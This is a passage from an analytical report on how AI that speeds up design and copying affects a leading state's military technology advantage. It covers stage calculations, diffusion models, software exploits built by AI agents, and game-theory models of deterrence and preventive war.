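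In small drones, that description fits China best. Its companies hold over 80 per cent of the world's commercial drone market and supply both sides in Ukraine. An American lead in cheap drones would be hard to keep if China could copy each design within weeks. A lead in stealth fighters would be easier to keep, because factories that make hobby drones can't make jet engines.

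## Calculating what happens to a lead

Two calculations show how faster invention and faster copying together change a lead. One adds up the stages of a single weapon, and the other follows a rivalry over many years. Numbers without a named source are illustrative.

### Adding up the stages

Suppose a leader takes ten years to invent a weapon and a follower takes six to copy it. Both then get the same AI, which speeds up design a great deal, testing somewhat and production set-up only a little. Dividing each stage's time by its speed-up gives the new times, in years:

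| Stage | AI speed-up | Invention without AI | Invention with AI | Copying without AI | Copying with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 times | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Testing | 1.5 times | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Production set-up | 1.2 times | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| **Total** | | **10.0** | **5.5** | **6.0** | **3.8** |

Computer scientists use the same sum, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up parts of it. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a general version:

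overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

Here *w* is a stage's share of the original time and *s* is the factor by which it speeds up. The inventor in the table works 1.82 times as fast overall, and the copier 1.58 times as fast.

If the follower starts copying on the day the leader fields the weapon, the lag falls from 6 years to 3.8. But if the leader starts each new weapon as soon as it has fielded the last, it now produces a generation every 5.5 years instead of every ten. The relative lag, which is the share of each generation the follower spends without a copy, therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.69. It rises because AI is best at design work, and copying already lets the follower skip much of that. Design is 40 per cent of the inventor's work but only 25 per cent of the copier's.

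Better design tools wouldn't solve the follower's problem. Even if the follower could design its copy instantly, copying would take 3.4 years and the relative lag would be 0.62. To get back to 0.60, it would have to set up production about 1.6 times as fast as before AI, instead of 1.2 times. There is little evidence that AI speeds up testing and production, but the result doesn't depend on that. If AI sped up only design, the relative lag would still rise, to 0.70.

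*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, warns that real projects don't finish one stage before they start the next. If both sides set up production while they test, only the longer of the two stages adds to the total time. Invention then falls from 7 years to 3.5 and copying from 4 to about 2.5, so the relative lag rises from 0.57 to 0.70. Faster testing saves the follower no time in this version, because setting up its factory takes at least as long as testing.

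### When the follower starts

The answer changes if the follower steals the design before the leader fields the weapon, for example just as testing ends. Without AI, the leader still needs three years to set up production and the follower needs six to make its copy, so the lag is three years. With AI, the leader needs 2.5 years and the follower 3.8, so the lag is about 1.3 years. The relative lag falls from 0.30 to about 0.23.

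AI now helps the follower more because it takes 2.2 years off the copying and only six months off the leader's production set-up. On these numbers, AI lowers the relative lag if the theft happens before the leader is about 40 per cent of the way through that set-up, and raises it if the theft happens later.

Hesitation has the opposite effect. If a follower waits two years after the leader fields the weapon, its lag falls from 8 years to 5.8, but its relative lag rises from 0.80 to 1.05, so the leader has replaced the weapon before the copy arrives. The United States waited even longer to copy the Shahed.

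*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds something similar in a model of AI companies that can't observe a rival's new capability until some time after it exists. The longer this delay, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival responds. In the weapons example with AI, keeping the design secret from the end of testing until fielding nearly triples the lag, from 1.3 years to 3.8.

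### A model of steady copying

Adding up stages works for one weapon, but rivals usually copy each other continuously. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models this kind of rivalry in AI development. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so the follower learns fastest from the leader when it is furthest behind. The paper is about how long rivals could keep an agreement to pause AI, but its equation can also describe weapons.

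With constant speeds, the capability gap G changes like this:

dG/dt = g_L − g_F − δG

The left side is how fast the gap grows. On the right, g_L is the leader's speed, g_F is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each year. If the leader's research is faster, the gap widens until diffusion cancels the difference. It then stays at a level that also determines the lag:

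settled gap = (g_L − g_F) ÷ δ

lag = settled gap ÷ g_L

Suppose the leader advances by 1 unit of capability a year, the follower's own research adds 0.5 units a year, and diffusion closes a quarter of the gap each year. Without diffusion, the gap would grow by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 units a year, so with diffusion it settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 units. The leader covers 2 units in two years, so the lag is two years.

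If AI multiplies both sides' research speeds by *a* and the rate of diffusion by *b*, the gap changes by a factor of *a/b*. The lag changes by a factor of 1/*b*, because the leader also covers any given gap *a* times as fast.

| Research speed-up (a) | Diffusion speed-up (b) | Settled gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 units | 2 years |
| 4 times | 4 times | 2 units | 6 months |
| 4 times | 2 times | 4 units | 1 year |
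| 2 times | 4 times | 1 unit | 6 months |

If AI speeds up research and diffusion equally, the follower's lag in time shrinks, but the gap in weapon quality stays the same. If research speeds up more than diffusion, the lag can halve while the gap doubles. An intelligence agency that tracked only dates would then report that the follower was catching up, even though the leader's advantage in quality had doubled.

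If every generation adds the same amount of capability, the relative lag also changes by a factor of a/b. This explains the result from adding up the stages. AI made invention 1.82 times as fast and copying 1.58 times as fast, a ratio of 1.15, and 0.60 × 1.15 is 0.69.

The formula a/b assumes that AI speeds up both sides' research equally. If AI makes the leader's research four times as fast, the follower's only twice as fast, and diffusion four times as fast, the gap grows to 3 units and the lag is nine months. A follower with worse AI therefore falls somewhat further behind even if it copies just as fast.

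The gap also takes time to reach its new level. When research becomes four times as fast and diffusion twice as fast, the gap grows from 2 units to 4, but takes about 1.4 years to reach 3. Measurements from the first year or two after AI arrives would therefore understate the change.

A leader might also stop developing a weapon, for example after a budget cut. Gan shows that the follower then takes longer to catch up than the time it was behind, because diffusion slows as less remains to learn. In the example without AI, the follower is two years behind but needs 2.8 years to catch up. If AI makes both research and diffusion four times as fast, the follower needs about eight months.

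### Where constant speeds mislead

If research keeps accelerating, a follower that stays the same number of months behind the leader can fall rapidly further behind in capability. In Gan's main scenario, AI capability takes 18 months to rise from one milestone to another, and the first half of that rise takes about 15 of them. By Gan's formula, a follower three months behind would trail by about 4 per cent of the full rise near the start and by half of it at the end.

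A constant gap can also be misleading, because the follower may become able to close it faster. In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion, and could catch a halted leader in 12 months. If both sides pause, the gap stays fixed, but their computing power keeps growing. A follower that secretly resumes after one year then catches up in 8.6 months, and one that resumes after two years catches up in 5.7 months. Gan's inputs are illustrative and don't measure any real country. But a follower in weapons that builds factories and test ranges during a quiet period would also be closer to catching up than its weapons suggest.

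The speed of diffusion, δ, isn't constant either. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) uses a similar equation in which it also depends on a country's openness to trade and its capacity to absorb technology. An export ban or a shortage of machinists could therefore lower δ while AI raises it.

The East German record suggests a more serious problem with the equation, which assumes that followers learn most when the gap is widest. Stolen information helped East German industries most when the gap was small. If the gap reaches 4 units, as in the third row of the table, and the follower's industry can then absorb only half as much of what it sees, the gap will grow toward 8 units. A leader that pulls far enough ahead might become harder to copy because its rival no longer understands what it has stolen.

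### A software exploit

An *exploit* is a program that uses a flaw in software to break into a computer or take control of it. Copying one doesn't require a factory, so AI can speed up nearly all of the work. But a follower can't start until it learns that the flaw exists.

Before AI, that wait was most of the lag. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws that had no public fix. An exploit had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after someone found the flaw, and building it took a median of 22 days. If a follower learned of a flaw after 6.9 years and then took 22 days to build its own exploit, using AI to cut the building time to one day would shorten the lag by less than 1 per cent.

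AI could shorten the lead far more by finding the flaw independently. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile's flaws in a year. If AI led to ten times as many searches, each with the same chance of success, outsiders would find about 44 per cent.

Two reports suggest that independent discovery has become common. Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote on a security mailing list that maybe a third of valid security bugs are now reported to the project more than once (Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about, well before the public fix. Neither gives a yearly rate to compare with 5.7 per cent.

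Once a fix is public, a follower can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 100 such pairs without the source code. The best agent, which ran GPT-5.6, triggered the right flaw in 88 per cent of cases but built a working exploit in only 20 per cent. Claude Opus 5 triggered the flaw in 85 per cent and built an exploit in 6 per cent. The open-weight Kimi K3 triggered it in 64 per cent and built no working exploits.

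On 20 of the programs, the researchers also tested GPT-5.6 without the fixed version. It built two exploits without the fix and five with it. This suggests that copiers still have an easier job than inventors when both use AI, though 20 programs are a small sample. The test doesn't show whose work AI speeds up more, because nobody did the same tasks without AI.

Some attackers are already much faster than 22 days. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack in August 2026 in which one person directed a few hundred AI agents. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days, and breached their first victim less than four hours after starting.

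The overall figures have changed less. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication stayed at about 200. A large increase in newly published flaws could lower the median even if attackers were no faster. Ezra and Zhang also note that even before AI agents existed, attackers often exploited flaws that had no fix yet, so AI can't explain the whole trend.

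A copied exploit is also less useful than the original. The leader could use its exploit against anyone who ran the software, whereas a copy made from the fix works only on computers that don't have the fix yet. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that flaws already under attack take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). A follower that needs 22 days to build its copy has 65 days left before half of these flaws are patched. If AI cuts the 22 days to two, the follower has 85 days left, so copying 11 times as fast keeps the copy useful for only 31 per cent longer.

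Faster copying helps a follower more against targets that change quickly. RAND found that minor software updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. Suppose a follower catches the leader's exploit in use just after an update, and the next update happens to remove the flaw. Against phones, a copy that takes 22 days to make arrives too late, but one that takes two days works for 18. Against control systems, the faster copy works for 176 days instead of 156.

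### Drone guidance and a jet engine

Drone guidance is also mostly software, but someone has to test it in flight, install it and teach pilots to use it. A jet engine needs years of physical testing and a factory that can work to tiny tolerances. The table applies the stage calculation to both, listing design, testing and production in that order. The follower starts when the leader fields the product.

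| | Drone guidance | Jet engine |
|---|---|---|
| Time to invent | 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 weeks | 5 + 8 + 7 = 20 years |
| Time to copy | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 weeks | 3 + 8 + 9 = 20 years |
| AI speed-ups | 4, 2 and 1 | 4, 1.2 and 1.1 |
| Time to invent with AI | 8 weeks | 14.3 years |
| Lag with AI | 7.5 weeks | 15.6 years |
| Relative lag, without and with AI | 0.75, then 0.94 | 1.00, then 1.09 |

The follower gets better drone guidance 4.5 weeks sooner, but by then the leader has almost finished the next version. Early theft reverses the result, as it does with the larger weapon. If the follower steals the software when the leader finishes testing, the lag falls from 8 weeks to 3.5 and the relative lag falls from 0.50 to 0.44.

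A follower can learn much of the design from a wreck, but only after the leader has used the drone. In *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, Katola (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable, unencrypted object-recognition software in a crashed Russian drone. Even if such a find cut the follower's design time to zero, the relative lag with AI would be 0.81, still higher than before AI.

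Russia may be using AI to study captured guidance systems. In December 2026 the Russian state outlet Vesti quoted Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone centre, on his engineers' work on a Ukrainian Hornet drone. He said they had used neural networks to break into its software, then made it fly simulated missions until they understood how it worked. Kuzyakin didn't say how long this took or mention a copy, so the claim doesn't help estimate the lag.

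Ideas for guidance are seldom scarce. The Ukrainian technology outlet AIN points out that American Tomahawk missiles already navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures in the 1980s. A cheap drone can now do the same. A lead in guidance therefore depends on frequent small improvements, and a follower's relative lag depends on how frequent they are. CEPA cites analysts who put the development cycle in Ukraine at a few weeks. If the leader issued an update every four weeks, a follower with a 7.5-week lag would be almost two versions behind.

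The jet engine example assumes that copying takes as long as inventing, as it roughly did for the J-20 fighter. AI shortens the lag by more than four years, but the follower remains over a generation behind. AI also makes stolen drawings less valuable. A full set could save the follower up to three years of design work without AI, but at most nine months with it, because the design work then takes only nine months. The drawings might still save some testing if they showed which designs had already failed.

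Better simulation could change the engine estimate more than better design. If AI made testing three times as fast for both sides, the follower's lag would fall from 15.6 to 11.6 years. But simulators need data from real engines, and the leader has more of it. If only the leader could test faster, the lag would stay at 15.6 years while the leader produced a new engine every 10.3 years, making the relative lag about 1.5.

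The leader can also waste this advantage. If it waits ten years after fielding one engine before starting the next, its generation time rises from 14.3 years to 24.3. The follower's relative lag then falls to 0.64, even though the follower has changed nothing.

### Errors that change the answer

Analysts can easily mistake a copy that looks like the original for one that performs as well. In the tests by Wijayadi and colleagues, counting every flaw that the best agent triggered as a successful copy would give more than four times the true number. The J-20's lag behind the F-22 ended after 12 years if a look-alike counts, but it is still growing if the copy must perform as well. An analyst should therefore name a performance level in advance, such as hitting a moving vehicle under jamming in half of all attempts, and treat the lag as over only when the copy reaches that level.

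Counting prototypes as fielded weapons can reverse the result. In the ten-year example, suppose an analyst measures copying only until the follower finishes testing, leaving out production. AI then appears to cut copying time from 3.5 years to 1.7, and the relative lag from 0.35 to 0.31. This makes AI seem to have helped the follower, although the relative lag for fielded weapons has risen from 0.60 to 0.69. The error grows with AI because AI shortens production least, so production becomes a larger share of the total copying time.

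The delay between two countries' weapons can be much longer than the delay between their AI models, so it is also a mistake to treat the two as the same. In the same example, getting AI three months late delays the follower's weapon by only a little over two months, but the weapon still arrives almost four years after the leader's. If the follower's model also makes design only twice as fast, instead of four times, the lag grows by several more months.

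Detected cases aren't a fair sample of all copying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws became public, while governments mainly want to know how often rivals find them in secret. Their 5.7 per cent could overstate that rate, because many public discoveries come from people who aren't rivals, or understate it, because a spy agency that finds a flaw won't announce it.

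Even open attacks are hard to count. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, runs vulnerable computers as decoys to observe attackers. The decoys recorded attacks on only 61 of the 495 flaws that the company added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, about one in eight. It learned of most of the others from other organisations. An analyst who relied on one such source would miss most of the known cases and all the unnoticed ones. Copied weapons are probably also hard to count, since a follower may show off a copy that makes its industry look good and hide one that would warn the leader. Analysts can reduce the error by choosing a list of weapons before they look for copies, and by also recording the weapons that nobody seems to have copied.

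## Whether faster copying calms rivalry by making rivals equal

If a follower can match each new weapon quickly, the leader has less time to make threats with it, and both sides soon become vulnerable again. Spying to copy a weapon may also reveal a rival's true strength. Each of these effects could calm the rivalry. But faster copying doesn't always make rivals more equal, because the leader may also replace its weapons sooner.

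### What a short lead is worth

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model two states that share a continuing benefit, such as the income from a disputed oilfield. A state that alone has a new weapon is more likely to win a war, so it can demand a larger share. Once both have the weapon, the other state demands a share that fits the new balance of power and gets it without a war, so the concession the first state won by threats lasts only while it alone has the weapon.

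In the ten-year example, AI cuts the lag from 6 years to 3.8. If the leader gets an extra 20 per cent of the oil income while it alone has the weapon, its gain from each weapon falls from 1.2 years' worth of that income to about 0.8. But it also fields a new weapon every 5.5 years instead of every ten, so it is ahead 69 per cent of the time instead of 60, and its average extra share rises from 12 per cent to almost 14. Faster copying therefore makes threats less profitable in the long run only if the relative lag falls.

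A leader can also keep some gains after a rival copies its weapon. It could use a two-year lead to seize an island, and the follower would then have to fight to get it back, even with an equal weapon. A short lead may tempt the leader to attack while it is still ahead.

Faster copying could still make the follower less afraid of coming second. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss a race to build AI that matches the best people at all mental work. They point out that losing would be much less frightening if the winner could not dominate the others, who might then catch up.

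### Mutual vulnerability

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons make rivals cautious: "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" A country that starts a conventional war can hope to win, and expects to survive if it loses. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s expecting an easy victory. But in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American and Soviet leaders didn't need an exact count of each other's weapons to know they might be annihilated.

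On this view, the sooner a follower gets the bomb, the sooner both sides become careful. But Waltz wanted the bomb to spread gradually, which he called "better than no spread and better than rapid spread" in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009). He thought rapid changes could unsettle international politics, so his argument offers little reassurance if AI helps many countries get the bomb within a few years.

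The argument is also weaker for non-nuclear weapons. An old nuclear missile can still destroy a city after the enemy has built a better one, because the two missiles never fight each other. A battleship or fighter plane does have to fight the enemy's, so a rough copy may lose. In 1914, Germany and France believed their forces were evenly matched, and both still hoped for victory. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* gives the example of the machine gun, which helped attackers when only one side had it. When both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War, in which attacks failed but the war continued.

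Equal forces can even encourage an attack if striking first gives an advantage. Suppose two rivals each keep 90 attack drones at known bases, and one drone can destroy three parked ones. Whoever attacks first needs only 30 drones to destroy the other side's 90, and has 60 left. If both sides instead hide their drones so well that an attacker loses three for each one it destroys, an attack with all 90 destroys only 30 and leaves the defender with 60. The rivals start equal in both cases, but only the second gives them a reason to wait. Nuclear forces have the same problem. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, looking ahead to the 1960s, called the nuclear balance precarious and said maintaining it would take sustained effort.

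Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, doubts that new nuclear states will reliably make that effort. Military organisations and bureaucracies manage the weapons, and their habits and interests can lead to disaster even when national leaders are rational. Sagan thinks deterrence is stable only if neither side attacks during the transition to nuclear weapons, both have forces that can survive a first strike, and neither starts a nuclear war by accident. AI could make the second requirement harder to meet in time. If it helps states design bombs faster but not build protected bases faster, a follower's weapons will be vulnerable for longer.

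### Two rivalries after the follower caught up

The Soviet Union matched the American atomic bomb in 1949, and the two countries never fought a general war. Waltz attributes this peace partly to nuclear weapons and partly to there being only two great powers, which made it easier for each to judge the other's strength. The calm was far from complete, since the Cuban missile crisis came 13 years after the first Soviet test.

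India and Pakistan had a different experience. India tested five nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. By the end of the month Pakistan claimed to have tested six, five to match India's new tests and one to answer India's 1974 test. The short delay is little evidence of how fast weapons can be copied, because both countries had worked on the bomb for years. But after the tests, each country knew that the other could retaliate.

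A year later, India and Pakistan were at war. In May 1999, India discovered what appeared to be Pakistani soldiers in the mountains near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Indian troops and aircraft attacked them for almost two months. India's prime minister told the US government that he might have to order attacks into Pakistan, and American satellite images showed Indian tanks preparing for an offensive. The fighting ended in July, when Pakistan's prime minister flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw.

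Before the Kargil war, the scholar Devin Hagerty called it an ironclad law that "nuclear states do not fight wars with each other". Kargil broke that law, though nuclear weapons may have helped to keep the war small. Indian forces stayed on their own side of the line throughout, which fits Waltz's view that nuclear states avoid large risks for small gains. The war itself fits less well with his view that they have little reason to fight for small gains.

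The two rivalries differed in more than how fast each side matched the other's weapons. As Sagan notes, the Americans and Soviets lived on opposite sides of the globe and had no territorial dispute. India and Pakistan share a border and had fought for decades over Kashmir, a dispute that copying a rival's weapon doesn't settle.

### When more than two states can copy

AI that helps China copy an American weapon may help other countries copy it too. Waltz argued that peace is harder to keep among several great powers than between two, because alliances shift and nobody can be sure who will fight on which side. He didn't expect nuclear weapons to create new great powers, since a great power also needs a large economy and strong conventional forces. Cheap drones won't create new great powers either, but they can make many small conflicts deadlier.

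New Zealand's Musket Wars show how a weapon can make some rivals more equal and others less so. In the early nineteenth century, European ships sold firearms to Maori tribes for goods the tribes had in abundance, but each ship could supply only the tribes near where it landed. Tribes with new muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes without them. Bas and Coe attribute this partly to fear of what those tribes would do once they had muskets too.

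Partial spread can be dangerous because it can increase the number of unequal pairs, in which one state has the weapon and the other does not. Suppose ten states get a weapon one after another. Nine pairs are unequal when the first state gets it, and 16 when the second does. The number peaks at 25, when five states have the weapon, and reaches zero only when all ten do. Faster copying would shorten this period if the same ten states took part. But if AI doubled both the speed of copying and the number of states taking part, the spread would last about as long, and up to 100 pairs would be unequal at once. Most of those pairs would not be enemies, but each new pair of enemies would add to the danger.

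This kind of spread is already under way. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange military knowledge, so a weapon that one of them copies may soon reach the others. They also report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. Drones have given the cartels a new way to attack without making them equal to any state's army.

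### What spies learn about a rival's strength

A spy who steals a weapon's plans also learns what the weapon can't do. This could prevent a war if the lagging rival would otherwise have overestimated the leader and panicked, or underestimated it and attacked.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examined when such knowledge makes a race safer. In their model, two states compete to be first with a powerful and dangerous technology, such as a new biological weapon. Each can go faster by spending less effort on safety. If the winner has neglected safety, it may cause a disaster that harms both. A state's performance is its capability minus its effort on safety, and

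chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × performance lead))

*m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that leads by 0.1 has a 65 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 6, and a 95 per cent chance if *m* is 30.

In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, knowing each other's capability made the race safer when *m* was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above. A state that sees it is far behind has little reason to take risks. Two states that see they are almost level both cut back on safety to get in front. In the extreme case, where even the smallest lead decides the race, their result for two states that know each other's capability simplifies to:

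chance of disaster = 1 − (capability gap ÷ enmity)

Enmity measures, from 0 to 1, how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. The chance is zero if the gap is larger than the enmity. The values in this table are illustrative.

| Capability gap | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.225 | 0.9 | 75% |
| 0.225 | 0.45 | 50% |

Faster copying could change both the gap between rivals and their enmity. It narrows the gap if it helps the follower more than the leader, which raises the risk from 50 to 75 per cent in the second row. But if the loser can soon copy the winner's technology, losing does less harm, so enmity should fall too. In the third row, halving both the gap and enmity leaves the risk at 50 per cent. For an ordinary weapon, the risk is probably low anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that even bitter rivals would take great risks to be first with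 a better fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm.

Models differ on how the gap between rivals affects bitter enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that found a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. If so, copying might calm the worst rivalries and make milder ones more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a reason for the second effect. In its model, a moderately hostile follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so helping it catch up can add a second state that takes the risk.

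These disasters are accidents, such as an escaped germ, so the models don't show whether better information prevents wars. Emery-Xu and colleagues also leave spying for future research and assume that both states are equally well informed. But spying is often one-sided, because the follower learns about the leader's weapon while the leader may not know what the follower took or how well it can use it. The follower may first learn from stolen plans that it is too far behind to compete, and then use them to get close enough to try.

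The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was based on false information about the Soviet arsenal. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to discourage the Americans from competing. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that it had four, while they had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the truth, had the Soviet Union shared it credibly, might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States added most of its missiles after learning the truth, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Some of those were probably already on order in 1961, but better information clearly did not stop the race.

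Information did not bring calm in the space race either. The Soviet Union showed everyone how far it had got when it launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, then hurried the American programme, which launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. Secrecy may be only part of the reason, since few of its neighbours could have built a bomb.

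### Secrecy as an answer to copying

A leading state that expects rivals to copy what it reveals has good reason to reveal less. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that companies may stop patenting inventions if AI lets competitors copy them from the patent. A state could likewise publish less research, hide its tests or plant false designs. Its rivals would find copying harder, but they would also know less about its strength and might assume the worst.

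In Bas and Coe's model, a follower hides its progress so that the leader can't tell when to attack. AI could make hiding easier, because a team that writes guidance software on its own computers is harder to detect than a new factory or test range. Both sides could therefore become less sure of each other even as their weapons became more alike.

A leader could instead offer to share some of its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But the follower has to value what it receives, and if AI lets it copy those discoveries anyway, the leader has less to offer.

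### The will to invent

An inventor who expects a rival to copy an invention soon may decide that it isn't worth the cost. Aghion and colleagues call this discouragement. They also describe an opposite effect, in which a company invents more to stay ahead of competitors that can copy its existing products. Easier copying can therefore encourage invention up to a point and then discourage it.

Suppose a company can develop a new product for $10 million and earn $4 million a year from it until someone copies it. The company already earns $3 million a year from an old product that the new one would replace.

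| How easy copying is | What the company gains from the new product | Does it invent? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can copy either product for five years | An extra $1 million a year, or $5 million | No |
| Rivals have copied the old product and need three years for the new one | $4 million a year, or $12 million | Yes |
| Rivals have copied the old product and need two years for the new one | $4 million a year, or $8 million | No |

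States differ from companies in ways that should weaken the discouragement. A state can't leave a rivalry with a hostile neighbour the way a company can leave an unprofitable market. It may pay for a two-year lead that would lose a company money, because falling behind could mean losing a war. It also pays the companies that design its weapons whether or not an enemy later copies the designs.

Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, found that states tend to spend most on developing a weapon when they are level with their rival. When one state is ahead, it outspends the other. This resembles the company that invents to stay ahead, and it counts against the idea that equality makes rivals relax. If AI helps followers draw level more often, military research budgets could rise, even if the rivals never fight.

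Faster copying may discourage invention more among followers than among leaders. A follower with AI might copy more and invent less, as East German industries did when they received more stolen technology. It would then pose less of a threat to the leader in new kinds of weapons, though it could still match the old ones.

Easy copying may also change what leaders try to invent. Aghion and colleagues expect some companies to respond by creating new kinds of product instead of improving existing ones. For a state, that could mean giving up on small improvements to drones and seeking an advantage that rivals can't soon match. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Had it worked, it could have made Soviet nuclear weapons much less useful and left the United States in a dominant position.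 Waltz's argument for calm depends on both sides remaining vulnerable, and he named a breakthrough in missile defence as the exception. Faster copying could push a leader to seek that kind of breakthrough, because ordinary leads would be too short to be worth much.

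## Whether a shrinking lead tempts the leader to strike

A leader that expects to lose its advantage may decide to fight while it still has one. A war begun for this reason is a *preventive war*. Faster copying ends the lead sooner, which can make war more tempting, but it can also make the lead too short for the leader to use.

### Why a deal can fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some deal that leaves both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that states can fail to reach such a deal even if they agree on who is stronger and understand each other's aims perfectly. The obstacle is a *commitment problem*. The follower can promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong.

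The leader may be tempted to strike even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later. Before 1914, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder against Austria in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. He doesn't blame the First World War on this fear alone, because German leaders at first hoped that Russia would back down. The fear made them more willing to risk a war if it didn't.

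In Fearon's model, the follower's chance of winning a war jumps from p₁ now to p₂ in the next period and then stays there. The leader does better by attacking now if

v × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − v)²

Here *c* is the harm war does to the leader, measured in periods' worth of the disputed prize, and *v* is the value of a benefit next period as a fraction of its value now. Suppose the follower's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.5, *v* is 0.9, and *c* is 1. The left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.01, so the leader attacks.

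Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same cause behind several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding a war. If war destroys a share *d* of the prize and the follower's chance of winning rises by Δ, states that care enough about the future fight when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

A rise of 0.3 leads to war if fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If fighting would destroy a quarter, the two sides keep the peace, because 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, which is less than 0.25.

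A follower can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon points out that European states which gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. A follower that has copied a weapon could offer to build only a few. But it can't give up what its engineers have learned, and the leader could hardly check that the follower had deleted every copy of a design or an AI model.

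### How long a lead has to last

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, counting all its future benefits, and a war would cost each of them 10. The leader has a 0.8 chance of winning a war now, but would have only a 0.5 chance after the follower catches up. War now is therefore worth 80 − 10 = 70 to the leader and 20 − 10 = 10 to the follower.

Both sides prefer any deal that gives the leader between 70 and 90. If they split the difference, the leader gets 80. Once the follower has caught up, war is worth 40 to each side, and the same kind of split gives the leader 50. If the lead covers a share *s* of the future, with later years counting for less, then

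value of waiting = 80 × s + 50 × (1 − s)

This is more than 70 only if the lead covers more than two-thirds of the discounted future. If each year counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, the lead has to last more than ten years.

An even split is only one possible deal. A frightened follower could concede the whole prize for as long as the lead lasts. Fearon's model allows this but assumes the follower later takes as much as it can. In Bas and Coe's model of how weapons spread, the leader starts from such a strong position that it later gives up only what it must.

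| Deal | Leader gets during the lead | Leader gets afterwards | Waiting beats war if the lead lasts more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even splits throughout | 80 | 50 | 10.4 years |
| Follower concedes everything, then takes all it can | 100 | 40 | 6.6 years |
| Follower concedes everything, then takes only what the leader must give | 100 | 60 | 2.7 years |

A follower that can make large concessions early can therefore prevent a war that equal splits would not prevent. But its government may not survive conceding an entire disputed province for three years, even if it expects to regain much of the territory.

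In the ten-year weapon example, AI cut the lag from 6 years to 3.8. With even splits, this lowers the leader's value of waiting from 64 to 60, while the value of war stays at 70, so the case for attacking gets stronger. With the most generous deal, waiting is still worth 73, so the leader does not attack.

These figures assume the leader never gains another lead. If it instead expects to field another weapon every ten years, or every 5.5 years with AI, it is ahead for 72 per cent of the discounted future without AI and 75 per cent with it, and waiting is worth slightly more than war in both cases. A leader that expects further advances therefore has much less reason to attack than one that expects none.

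### Leads too short to use

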